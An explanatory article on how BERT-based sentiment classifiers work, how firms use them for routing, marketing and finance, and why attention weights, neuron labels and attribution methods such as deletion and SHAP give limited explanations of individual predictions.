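# Interpretability limits of BERT and other deep language models in business decision support

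## How a BERT sentiment classifier works and what managers use it for

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language AI. Specifically, it is an encoder, which turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) but does not write text. Another component can use these vectors to sort the text into categories. Companies use BERT for tasks such as sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a piece of writing expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion.

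A sentiment classifier built on BERT takes a review, complaint or news item and returns a label with a probability, but no reasons. Interpretability researchers try to supply reasons afterwards, and how well they succeed matters to anyone who has to act on the label and answer for the result.

### From a review to a probability

Suppose a hotel guest writes "The room was not bad." *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps below for the smaller of its two models, which has 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The scores in the example are illustrative.

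The software first cuts the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while a rarer one such as "flightless" splits into "flight" and "less". The review becomes six tokens, counting the full stop. The software then adds a marker at each end, which makes eight.

Each token then gets an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. This is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the text, and one that distinguishes the first text from the second when the input is a pair. At this stage the token vector for "bad" is the same as in "a bad room", because the model has not yet combined it with any information from "not".

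That happens in the 12 layers, through an operation called self-attention. From every token's vector a layer computes three shorter ones, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, by multiplying with matrices that it learned in training. How strongly token *i* draws on token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

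Here *d* is the length of the key vector, 64 in this model, and the softmax function turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then adds up the value vectors of all tokens, each multiplied by its weight, and uses the result to update the vector at token *i*. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so the vectors at "not" and "bad" can each take in information from the other.

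Each layer does this 12 times in parallel with different matrices (the 12 "heads"), joins the results, and passes each vector through a further small network. Each head computes 64 weights for eight tokens, so the 144 heads compute 9,216 attention weights for a five-word review. Researchers disagree about whether these weights explain why the review got its label.

After the last layer the classifier keeps only one of the eight vectors, the one at the front marker, as a summary of the whole text. The classification layer multiplies its 768 numbers by one set of weights for "positive" and another for "negative", and adds up each set of products. Say the two sums are +0.6 and −0.4. Their difference, +1, is the log-odds of positive sentiment, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

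*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−1)) ≈ 0.73

Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 0.50, +2 to 0.88 and −1 to 0.27. When the probability is near 0 or 1, even a large change in the log-odds barely moves it, which is one reason methods that divide a prediction among its words often use log-odds instead. A firm can read a probability of 0.73 as "73 in 100 such reviews are positive" only if it has checked the classifier's probabilities against real outcomes, because ordinary training does not guarantee that they match.

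Negation makes it hard to score a review by adding up its words. In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) point out that "not terrible" means only that a film was less bad than a terrible one, not that it was good. A weighted word list, which adds up a fixed number for each word, is likely to score "not bad" as negative because "bad" is on the list. Socher and colleagues tested several models on negative sentences and their negations, and counted how often the negation made the output less negative, as it should. It did so in 27.3% of cases for a classifier that counted words and word pairs, and in 81.8% for their own network, which combined words step by step along the sentence's grammatical structure. BERT receives no grammatical structure as input, so however it treats "not", it learned to do so from text.

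### Pretraining and fine-tuning

It learns this in two stages. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues gave the model about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and the English Wikipedia. The procedure picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and had the model predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. In "The room was not [blank]", "bad", "clean" and "ready" are all good guesses and "the" is a poor one. Each wrong guess led to a small adjustment of the parameters. To keep the model from depending on the mask symbol, which never appears in real use, the procedure replaced one in ten of the chosen tokens with a random word and left another one in ten unchanged. The model was also trained at the same time to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. Pretraining took four days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

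This stage uses no sentiment labels, and Devlin and colleagues note that the summary vector is not yet a meaningful representation of a sentence. It becomes one in fine-tuning, when a firm or a researcher adds the classification layer and trains the model further on texts with known labels. For two labels, the new layer has only 1,536 weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts all 110 million of the model's existing parameters. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives the hotel review a 0.73 probability of being positive, the loss is 0.31 if an annotator marked the review as positive and 1.31 if the annotator marked it as negative, and the larger loss changes the parameters more.

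Fine-tuning takes little computation. Starting from the pretrained model, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce every result in their paper within an hour on a single cloud processor. This is much of BERT's appeal to companies, since someone else has paid for the expensive pretraining and the firm needs only a few thousand labelled examples of its own. It also means that no one at the firm wrote rules for interpreting "not bad" or any other phrase.

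### Two standard test sets

Most experiments on sentiment classifiers, and on explanations of them, use two collections of film reviews. One, SST-2, consists of single sentences. Socher and colleagues took 11,855 sentences from a review website and had three people rate each sentence, and every phrase within it, on a sliding scale from very negative to very positive. For the two-class version, which the "2" refers to, they dropped the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, leaving 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. *GLUE* (2018), a set of nine English language tasks that became a common benchmark for encoders, includes this version. The best model of 2013 classified 85.4% of the sentences correctly. BERT's smaller model reached 93.5% in 2018, an error rate of about one sentence in fifteen.

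The IMDB dataset, which Andrew Maas and colleagues named the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* in 2011, contains 50,000 complete, labelled reviews, often several paragraphs long. Half are for training and half for testing, and no film appears in both halves. Each label comes from the reviewer's own star rating, with four or fewer out of ten counted as negative and seven or more as positive.

The two sets measure slightly different things, because SST-2 labels record how readers judged a sentence and IMDB labels record how the writer rated the film. Neither set contains texts as lukewarm as "The room was not bad", a kind of remark that guests often leave on hotel websites. A firm that buys a classifier because of its SST-2 score knows only how the classifier performs on clear opinions about films, and needs to test it on the firm's own texts to learn more.

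### Who acts on the scores

Product and operations managers can use a BERT sentiment classifier to track complaints about a product. In *Development and Application of a Hybrid Deep Learning Model*, Golbazi (2025) trained a BERT-based classifier on labelled tweets, then used it to assign a sentiment and a theme to each of 200,000 tweets about McDonald's from two periods. Overall sentiment moved from negative towards neutral, complaints about the company's social responsibility persisted, and the remaining criticism became more concentrated on food, products and customer service. On test data, the classifier scored 0.86 for sentiment and 0.78 for detailed themes on the F1 measure, which combines false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. A manager could therefore trust the overall trend in sentiment more than the findings about specific themes.

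In finance, analysts, portfolio managers and credit officers use sentiment scores from news items and company reports. Borchert, Coussement and colleagues (2024), in *Industry-Sensitive Language Modeling for Business*, list forecasting from news and predicting business failure and loan defaults among the uses of text analysis in this field. Some words have different meanings in finance than in everyday language ("liability" in an annual report is an accounting term, not a complaint), so researchers have made specialized versions of BERT, such as the FinBERT models for financial text. Borchert and colleagues pretrained their own encoder, BusinessBERT, on company websites, management reports and business research. It clearly outperformed the standard model on three of four types of business task, by between 1% and about 6% on average.

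Routing is the most immediate use. The classifier scores each incoming customer message, and those below some threshold, such as a 0.30 probability of positive sentiment, go to an experienced member of staff. The rest wait in the ordinary queue, as our hotel guest's message would with its score of 0.73. A service agent eventually handles each message, but the software has already determined when, perhaps without anyone looking at the score.

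The effect of an error differs between these uses. An aggregate decision rests on totals over many texts, where errors partly cancel out. If 70% of 10,000 reviews are positive and a classifier mislabels 6.5% of each class, it will report 67.4% positive. If the true share falls to 60% the next month, it will report 58.7%. The manager sees a drop of 8.7 points instead of 10, and would probably respond the same way to either. Errors are a bigger problem when they mostly go in one direction. If the classifier reads "not bad" as negative, and guests from one country write it far more often than others, the hotels they favour will look worse than they are, and collecting more reviews will not correct this.

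A single-case decision concerns one person or one text, so average accuracy does not help a customer whose urgent complaint was sent to the wrong queue. Some decisions are of both kinds. Li, Guo and Liu (2025), in *BERT-based Consumer Sentiment Analysis for Personalized Marketing Strategies*, grouped customers by the sentiment of their reviews and gave each group its own recommendations and time-limited offers. The conversion rate, the share of users who take the step the seller wants, rose from 25.0% to 32.7%. This gain reflects the whole campaign, including the offers, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from the sentiment labels. The marketing manager judges such a campaign by its total result, but each customer got or missed an offer because of how a model scored that customer's reviews.

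### Encoders and generative models in 2026

BERT is old by the standards of the field but still widely used. Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, has listed 95.3 million downloads for the original version. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) reports that the site's most popular model in July 2026 was another small encoder, one that compares sentences, with 255.4 million downloads. Downloads are a rough measure, since an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, and they do not show what anyone uses the model for.

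*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, a newer encoder pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. It accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, while the original BERT accepts only 512, so a firm using BERT has to cut or split longer complaints. ModernBERT's smaller version averages 88.4 on the GLUE tasks, against 84.7 for BERT. It also runs about 60% faster on texts of mixed length, such as those in a company's inbox. Warner and colleagues were surprised by how many working systems still relied on the original.

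Many firms now skip fine-tuning and use a generative model such as GPT or Claude. These models differ from BERT in design as well as size. Each token attends only to the tokens before it, and the model is trained to predict the next token. To classify a review, the firm writes an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative?"), appends the review, and takes the model's continuation as the answer. The firm needs no labelled examples, or only a handful in the instruction, and can add a category by editing the instruction. It can also ask for a reason, which the model will give in fluent prose. An encoder such as BERT can return only the labels it was fine-tuned on, but it always returns a score with them, and the firm can set a threshold on that score. A generative model returns text, and the firm can get a comparable score only if the provider makes token probabilities available.

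Fine-tuned encoders are also much cheaper to run than generative models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared them with GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 on sorting encyclopaedia entries into fixed topics. A million requests cost between $7 and $11 with the encoders and between $463 and $2,702 with the generative models. Adding worked examples to the instructions made the requests about four times as long, and the generative models still did not outperform the best encoder. The exact price ratio will not carry over to hotel reviews, because prices change quickly and the study classified topics rather than sentiment. But the size of the difference gives a firm with millions of short texts and a fixed set of labels good reason to keep its encoder.

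### The question "why?"

Whichever model a firm uses, someone will eventually ask the manager to explain a result. A colleague may ask why the satisfaction figure fell in March, a customer why a complaint lay unread for nine days, and an auditor why the firm let software decide that. A score of 0.73 answers none of these questions. Knowing which words moved the scores may answer the colleague's question, but it may not answer the auditor's, which is whether relying on the score was reasonable. In *Transparency and accountability in AI decision support*, published in the journal *Decision Support Systems*, Kim, Park and Suh (2020) argued that people hesitate to base crucial decisions on black-box text models, and proposed visual explanations for a convolutional network, an older design than BERT.

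## Opacity: why the inside of a transformer gives no readable reasons

The opacity of a "black box" model like BERT depends as much on who is asking and what they want to know as on the software. A model is opaque to someone who lacks access to the facts about it that would answer their question. Suppose our hotel guest asks why the message waited in the ordinary queue. The firm can answer completely: the message scored 0.73, and only messages below 0.30 go to an experienced agent. If the guest then asks why the message scored 0.73, nobody at the firm, including the engineer who built the classifier, has a comparable answer.

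Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, traced the opacity of systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way machine learning works at the scale where it is useful. The firm can address the first by publishing its threshold and the second by teaching a service manager what log-odds are. Neither step removes the third, because even an engineer who can print out every parameter and explain every operation cannot say why the score was 0.73 and not 0.60.

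Even a very simple model can be opaque to someone who has no access to it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the credit-scoring company FICO cites interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors such as debt ratio and the number of late payments. An analyst with the weights can see how much one more late payment changes the score, while a loan applicant without them has only a rough idea. The rest of this section concerns the opacity that remains even for engineers who have full access to a model and the training to understand it.

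### What makes a model readable

Lipton offers two tests for whether a person can read a model. The model is *simulatable* if a person could work through every step of the calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can grasp. (Lipton also asks whether we understand the training procedure. We can prove that training reaches a unique solution for linear models, but not for deep networks.) *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these two tests, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow a whole tree.

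A weighted word list does well on both tests when it is short. It calculates

log-odds = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where *x*ⱼ is the number of times word *j* occurs, *w*ⱼ is its weight and *b* is a constant. Say that *b* is 0.1, "not" has a weight of −0.4, "bad" has −1.5, and the other words in "The room was not bad" have zero. The log-odds are −1.8, which gives a 0.14 probability of positive sentiment. The answer is wrong, but a manager with a pencil can find out why in a minute. The formula subtracts 1.5 for "bad" whatever the words around it, so "not" has no way to change what "bad" contributes.

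The usual fix is to give word pairs their own entries. If "not bad" gets a weight of +2.3, the log-odds rise to +0.5 and the probability to 0.62. The model is still easy to calculate by hand, but its weights are harder to interpret. "Bad" still has a weight of −1.5, although the phrase "not bad" now adds 0.4 in total. The same difficulty arises in Lipton's medical example, where the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. People easily forget that a weight in a linear model describes what an input adds given all the other inputs.

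A model's size also affects how readable it is. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently readable, and that a large enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Nobody can keep 10,000 word weights in mind. But with a linear model, unlike with BERT, a person can still check the prediction for a single short review, because only the weights of the words in that review matter.

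### What readability costs in accuracy

Firms would have little reason to accept the opacity of transformers if readable models were as accurate. Some researchers, notably the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argue for readable models wherever the stakes are high. How much accuracy a firm loses by using a readable model depends on the texts and on the quality of the word list.

The standard sentiment word list in finance is the Loughran-McDonald lexicon, which experts compiled by hand. Rizinski, Peshov and colleagues (2024), in *Sentiment Analysis in Finance*, tested a version with 246 positive and 1,485 negative words on 885 sentences of financial news. It classified only 30.3% correctly, mainly because of its limited coverage. The lexicon could not classify 522 of the sentences (59%), and the researchers counted all of these as errors. On the remaining 363 it was right 75.3% of the time.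 Its mistakes are easy to diagnose. For example, it classified a sentence about a Finnish company completing an acquisition "for an undisclosed sum" as negative because "undisclosed" was the only word in the sentence that was on the list.

Rizinski and colleagues then built a larger lexicon, XLex, from a transformer. They fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and ran it on thousands of financial headlines. They set the lexicon's weights using SHAP, which scores how much each word contributes to a prediction. XLex classified 83.7% of the 885 sentences correctly, and 84.3% when combined with the expert list. It ran about 87 times faster than RoBERTa on an ordinary processor and took up 363 kilobytes, compared with RoBERTa's 1.32 gigabytes.

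The combined lexicon's accuracy of 84.3% deserves caution, because 774 of the 885 sentences are positive and a program that always answered "positive" would score 87.5%. That program would miss every negative sentence, while the lexicon found 72% of them. But when the lexicon called a sentence negative, it was right only 43% of the time, so a credit officer using it to look for bad news would find that more than half the alarms were false. Rizinski and colleagues quote an accuracy of 94% for RoBERTa, but that figure comes from an earlier survey, so the difference of about ten points is only a rough guide to how much accuracy the lexicon loses.

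In exchange, XLex gives a firm a word list that anyone can open and check for odd entries. The published sample lists "abet" as slightly positive, although the expert lexicon has it as negative, and "peter" as slightly negative, presumably because of news in which some Peter appeared. An editor can delete both in seconds, but if RoBERTa has picked up a similar association, there is no entry to delete. However, XLex explains only its own predictions. It adds up average word weights and RoBERTa does not, so the two can disagree about a sentence, and when they do, XLex's weights don't explain RoBERTa's prediction.

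IMDB film reviews allow a fairer comparison, since half of the texts are positive. Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained several models on them in *From TF-IDF to Transformers*. The readable models used TF-IDF, which counts words and short phrases but gives less weight to those that occur in many reviews. The best of these, a linear model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and phrases of up to three words, classified 89.6% of reviews correctly. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 92.6%, and RoBERTa 93.0%. The transformers might have scored higher with more text, since they received at most 128 tokens of each review.

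The linear model therefore made about 10 errors per 100 reviews and RoBERTa made 7. This difference may hardly matter for an aggregate decision. If errors are equally common in both classes, a 10-point fall in the share of positive reviews will show up as 7.9 points with the linear model and 8.6 with RoBERTa. But the extra errors may not fall on customers at random. Shanto and colleagues report an error rate of 7.9% on straightforward reviews, 16.8% on reviews with complicated negation, such as "not without its advantage", and 18.9% on sarcastic ones. All the models had trouble with such texts, but special handling of negation improved the traditional models by 3 to 4 points and the transformers by only 1 or 2, which suggests that the transformers had already learned part of it. Using phrases of up to three words instead of single words improved the traditional models by about 4 points. So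 a readable model can capture a good part of what BERT adds over a naive word list, but not the part that involves the kind of sentence where a reader would most like an explanation.

### What blocks reading in BERT

BERT fails the simulation test by a wide margin. About 85 million of its 110 million parameters are in its 12 layers, and the model applies nearly all of them to each token. Processing the eight tokens of "The room was not bad" therefore takes about 680 million multiplications. At one multiplication per second, a person working nonstop would need more than 21 years.

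Even a very long computation could be summarised if its steps had meanings, as an accountant summarises a million transactions. The last step of BERT's classifier is a linear model, a weighted sum of the summary vector's 768 numbers, and is no harder to calculate than a word-list score. But while *x*ⱼ in a word list is the number of times "bad" occurs, in BERT it is the 341st number of a vector, and no one has a name for it. BERT's final layer therefore fails Lipton's second test, which requires the inputs themselves to have a meaning.

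These numbers are hard to trace back to the words because self-attention mixes the words' vectors, and from the second layer on it combines vectors that are already mixtures. By the last layer, the vector in the position of "bad" also carries information from other words, and the summary vector draws on all of them. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, saw signs of this in an image transformer, which treats patches of a picture as tokens. In early layers, some patches were much more sensitive than others to a concept such as "striped", but the differences shrank in deeper layers. They hypothesize that attention had spread the information to patches without stripes.

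### The interpretability illusion

The 768 numbers may have meanings that a closer search would find. Researchers can pick one number, which they call a neuron, run many sentences through the model, and read the sentences that give it the highest values. If those sentences have something in common, the neuron may detect it.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, and found that the same neuron showed different patterns in different collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were all questions about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had seen only one of these collections would have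 described the neuron confidently but wrongly.

To find out how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT: the Quora questions, a set of Wikipedia passages prepared for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. They chose 25 random neurons from the last layer's summary vector and 33 random directions, each an arbitrary weighted combination of all 768 neurons. Two annotators looked at the top ten sentences for each neuron and direction and noted any pattern. They also looked at 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences, mixed in with the others, and did not know which sets were random.

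Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the random sentences. The annotators were therefore not just imagining patterns, although imagination played some part, since some found patterns far more readily than others. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. This is evidence against the idea that each neuron has its own function.

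Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the result to the geometry of the vectors. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other, and so alike, whether or not that direction represents a concept. In a different collection, the furthest sentences come from another part of the space and have a different feature in common.

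The study did find some patterns that held across collections. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs tested, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. The word "not" was linked to 77 neurons, among the most of any word. So BERT does register negation, but an engineer can't look in any single place to find out what it did with the "not" in our review.

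The BERT in this experiment had not been fine-tuned, and fine-tuning is what makes the summary vector meaningful. A sentiment classifier might be easier to interpret because it has at least one direction with a known role, the one along which its final layer separates positive from negative. Still, a firm that labels a neuron "dirty room" based on hotel reviews should not expect the label to hold for restaurant reviews or insurance complaints without checking.

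### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

If single neurons are the wrong unit, there may be a better one. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's vectors in terms of a long list of candidate features. It approximates a vector *h* as

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

where each *d* is a direction, each *f* says how strongly that feature is present, and *c* is a constant. Training pulls in two ways: the sum should come close to the original vector, and almost all of the *f* values should be zero for any one text. With many more features than neurons, each feature can afford to be specific. Circuit analysis then traces how features in one layer affect those in the next, and tests the account by intervening. If a feature carries the negation in "not bad", then suppressing it should push the prediction towards negative.

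*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used interventions, without a sparse autoencoder, to find a single direction that largely captured sentiment in several generative models. When the direction was removed from a model classifying film-review sentences, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at the commas alone. The model had gathered the sentiment of the preceding words at the commas, which a reader would not have highlighted as a reason for the classification.

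These tools still have serious limits for someone who uses a BERT classifier and has a complaint to answer. The autoencoder's sum is only approximate, and the part it misses may matter in that case. People usually name the features by reading the texts that activate them most. That procedure misled the researchers with neuron 221, so the names need to be checked on other text collections and by intervention. Most of the work concerns generative models, so a firm would have to train and label features for its own classifier, and perhaps repeat this after further fine-tuning. Even specialists with a large budget get partial results. When Anthropic researchers traced circuits in one of the company's Claude models in 2025, they reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An engineer can use such findings to discover that a classifier relies on something it should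 not, but I know of no reason to think a service manager could use them to explain why one message scored 0.73.

### Attention as a built-in explanation

Attention weights seem to offer a way to explain a transformer's output. The model already computes them, and a developer can shade each word by its weight. Many papers have presented such shaded text as an explanation, implying, for example, that the model called a review negative because of the darkest words.

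Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, put this to the test. They mostly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word in both directions and carries a running summary along. A single attention layer then averages the resulting vectors *h*ₜ with weights *α*ₜ, and the classifier scores the average:

*p* = sigmoid(*θ* · Σ *α*ₜ*h*ₜ)

If the attention weights explain the prediction, they argued, then words with high weights should also come out as important by other measures. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change at each word, and with the effect of deleting each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. On film-review sentences, *τ* between attention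 and gradients averaged about 0.39, so the two agreed on the order of roughly 70% of word pairs. Between attention and deletion, it averaged about 0.34. Gradients and deletion agreed better with each other than attention did with either.

The other test was to change the weights and see whether the prediction changed too. In one negative review, which called the film "a waste of time", the network gave "waste" a high weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Jain and Wallace found a different set of weights that favoured "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically moved the output by 0.006. The network therefore gives the same answer whether a picture of its weights shows "waste" or "was" in dark red, although only "waste" would persuade anyone as a reason.

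*τ* with gradients rose to 0.69 on the same sentences in simple networks that computed each vector from one word alone. I think the difference comes from the same mixing problem. In a recurrent network, the vector at "was" already contains information about the rest of the review, so the classifier can get much the same sentiment wherever the attention falls.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the vectors that matter to the attention layer, which is an easier task than identifying important words. Their models predicted star ratings for films, Yelp businesses and Amazon products, and classified questions by topic. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In the vast majority of cases it did not, even in models where the layer weighted ten or fewer sentences.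 This may be partly because long reviews make the same point several times.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention did better than a random order but often much worse than a ranking by gradients. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

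The best-known reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), came within months and objected to the experiments with altered weights. As Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, they first checked whether attention was useful on each dataset. Where a model with fixed, equal weights performed about as well, they set the dataset aside, since attention cannot explain much if the model does not need it. They also thought it too easy to search for alternative weights one review at a time with the rest of the network frozen, since a trained model might never produce those weights. So they trained a complete rival model to give similar predictions with different attention across a whole dataset. It succeeded, but its weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. When they passed both sets of weights to a simple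 network that processed each word separately, the original weights led to better predictions, which suggests that they held information about the task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed only that the experiments had not ruled out attention as an explanation of a prediction, not that attention gives the one true account. Much of the disagreement is over which of these an explanation has to be. If it only has to be one reasonable story about how the output could have come about, attention may qualify. A manager who tells a customer "the system marked your message as negative because of this word" is making a stronger claim, and it matters for that claim that other weights would have given the same result.

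In the correlation test, low agreement with gradients counts against attention only if gradients are right, as Neely and colleagues pointed out in later work cited by Chaszczewicz. They also found little agreement among a range of explanation methods. Serrano and Smith's removal experiments are harder to dismiss on these grounds because they check each ranking against what the model does.

All of this concerned networks with one or two attention layers. The smaller BERT has 144 heads, so someone has to decide which weights to show or how to average them. Some heads do follow patterns that a linguist would recognise. Eggen and colleagues cite studies in which particular heads of BERT attended to a fixed neighbouring position or to a grammatical relation. But the weights only describe how information is routed. If a head connects "not" with "bad", we know that information could flow between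 the two words, but we don't know what the model did with it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines cases in which a generative model was told not to use a certain word. Among the hardest cases, attention to the instruction was almost identical whether the model obeyed or failed. The words "Do not" got 0.6% of the attention in both outcomes, and the forbidden word got about 1.2% when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed.

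Eggen and colleagues compared the methods on BERT models fine-tuned on SST-2, IMDB and AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic. Each method ranked the tokens in a text by importance. The researchers then masked the top 10%, 20% and 50% and combined the resulting drops in the predicted class's probability into one score. A higher score means that the method had found tokens the model relied on.

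| How the tokens were ranked | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention alone, best version | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention combined with gradients, best version | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

The best attention-only version used the front marker's attention to each token, averaged over all layers and heads. It did clearly better than chance, as attention had in the older networks, but clearly worse than SHAP. The combined version multiplies each attention weight by how much a small increase in it would raise the score for the predicted class, and ignores the weight if an increase would lower that score. It matched SHAP on SST-2 and beat it on IMDB, with a fraction of the computation. So attention can contribute to an explanation once another measure links it to the output.

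Eggen and colleagues caution that their scores measure effects on the output, while attention weights may describe relations between words that such scores do not capture. The test also suits SHAP particularly well, because SHAP works by masking tokens. However, a manager who wants to know which words moved a customer's score needs a measure of effects on the output. SHAP provides this without reading the model's weights. It hides some of the words, runs the classifier again, and records how the score changes.

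## Attribution: scoring the words behind a prediction

An attribution method gives each word or token in a text an attribution score, which measures how much it contributed to one prediction. In a sentiment classifier, a positive score usually means the word pushed the output towards "positive", and a negative score that it pushed the other way. Software typically shows the scores as coloured text or a bar chart.

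Different methods can give the same word very different scores. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to one BERT model and one SST-2 sentence. The token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from the fourth. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked actors' names to a label would not know which score to trust. Some such disagreements come from poor approximation, but many arise because the methods measure different things.

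### What it means for a word to count

A two-word review shows the problem. Suppose a guest writes only "not bad", and the classifier gives the following illustrative outputs for the phrase and its parts.

| Text | Log-odds | Probability of positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.50 |
| not | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| bad | −2 | 0.12 |
| not bad | +1 | 0.73 |

Did "bad" count for or against a positive label? Added to an empty text, it lowers the log-odds by 2. Added to "not", it raises them by 1.2. Both statements are true of the same classifier, and one formula reproduces all four rows:

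log-odds = −0.2*n* − 2*b* + 3.2*nb*

Here *n* is 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and *b* is defined the same way for "bad". The first two terms give the effect of each word alone. The last term adds 3.2 only when both words are present, so it cannot be assigned to either word by itself. A method that reports one number per word therefore needs a rule for dividing the 3.2, and the classifier does not determine that rule. The central claim of *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), is that every method defines importance through assumptions, and that a score means little to someone who does not know them.

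### Deleting one word

The simplest method removes a word and runs the classifier again:

score(*i*) = *f*(whole text) − *f*(text without word *i*)

where *f* is the classifier's log-odds. Without "not" the phrase drops from +1 to −2, so "not" scores +3. Without "bad" it drops from +1 to −0.2, so "bad" scores +1.2. A 30-word review needs only 31 runs, one for the whole text and one for each word.

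Each score measures how the output would have differed if the guest had left out that one word. The scores are not shares of the output. They add up to 4.2, while the log-odds are only 1, because deletion counts the full 3.2 toward each word.

When words repeat each other's meaning, the sum of their scores can be far too small. Suppose the log-odds are −3 with either "dirty" or "filthy" alone and −3.2 with both. Deleting one word leaves the other in place, so each scores only −0.2. A manager who read the scores as shares of the prediction would conclude that neither word had much to do with the negative label.

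### Shapley values

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's winnings among the players who earned them together. When the rule is applied to text, the words are the players and the log-odds are the winnings. The calculation starts from the empty text, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each one changes the log-odds. Since these changes depend on the order in which the words are added, each word's score is its average change over all possible orders.

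Our phrase has two possible orders. If "not" comes first, it contributes −0.2, and "bad" then contributes +1.2. If "bad" comes first, it contributes −2, and "not" then contributes +3. The averages are +1.4 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad", which add up to 1. For "dirty" and "filthy", the same procedure gives −1.6 for each word.

The general formula is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

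where *d* is the number of words and *S* runs over every set of words that excludes word *i*. The second bracket is what word *i* adds to that set. The first is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. With two words, both fractions are one half.

So "bad" scores +1.2 by deletion and −0.4 by Shapley, and both scores are correct. Deletion measures the effect of "bad" only with "not" in place, where "bad" raises the score. Shapley also includes the effect of "bad" without "not", which lowers the score enough to outweigh that increase. A service agent who wants to know whether the message would have scored lower without "bad" needs the deletion score, while an analyst who wants to divide the whole output among the words needs a method like Shapley's.

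Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this rule. They treat an explanation as a small model, *φ*₀ + *φ*₁*z*₁ + *φ*₂*z*₂ + …, in which each *z* is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is not, and *φ*₀ is the output for the empty text. They proved that only Shapley values give such a model all three of the following properties. First, the scores and *φ*₀ add up to the classifier's output. Second, a word missing from the text scores zero. Third, if a change to the classifier makes a word contribute at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's score does not fall.

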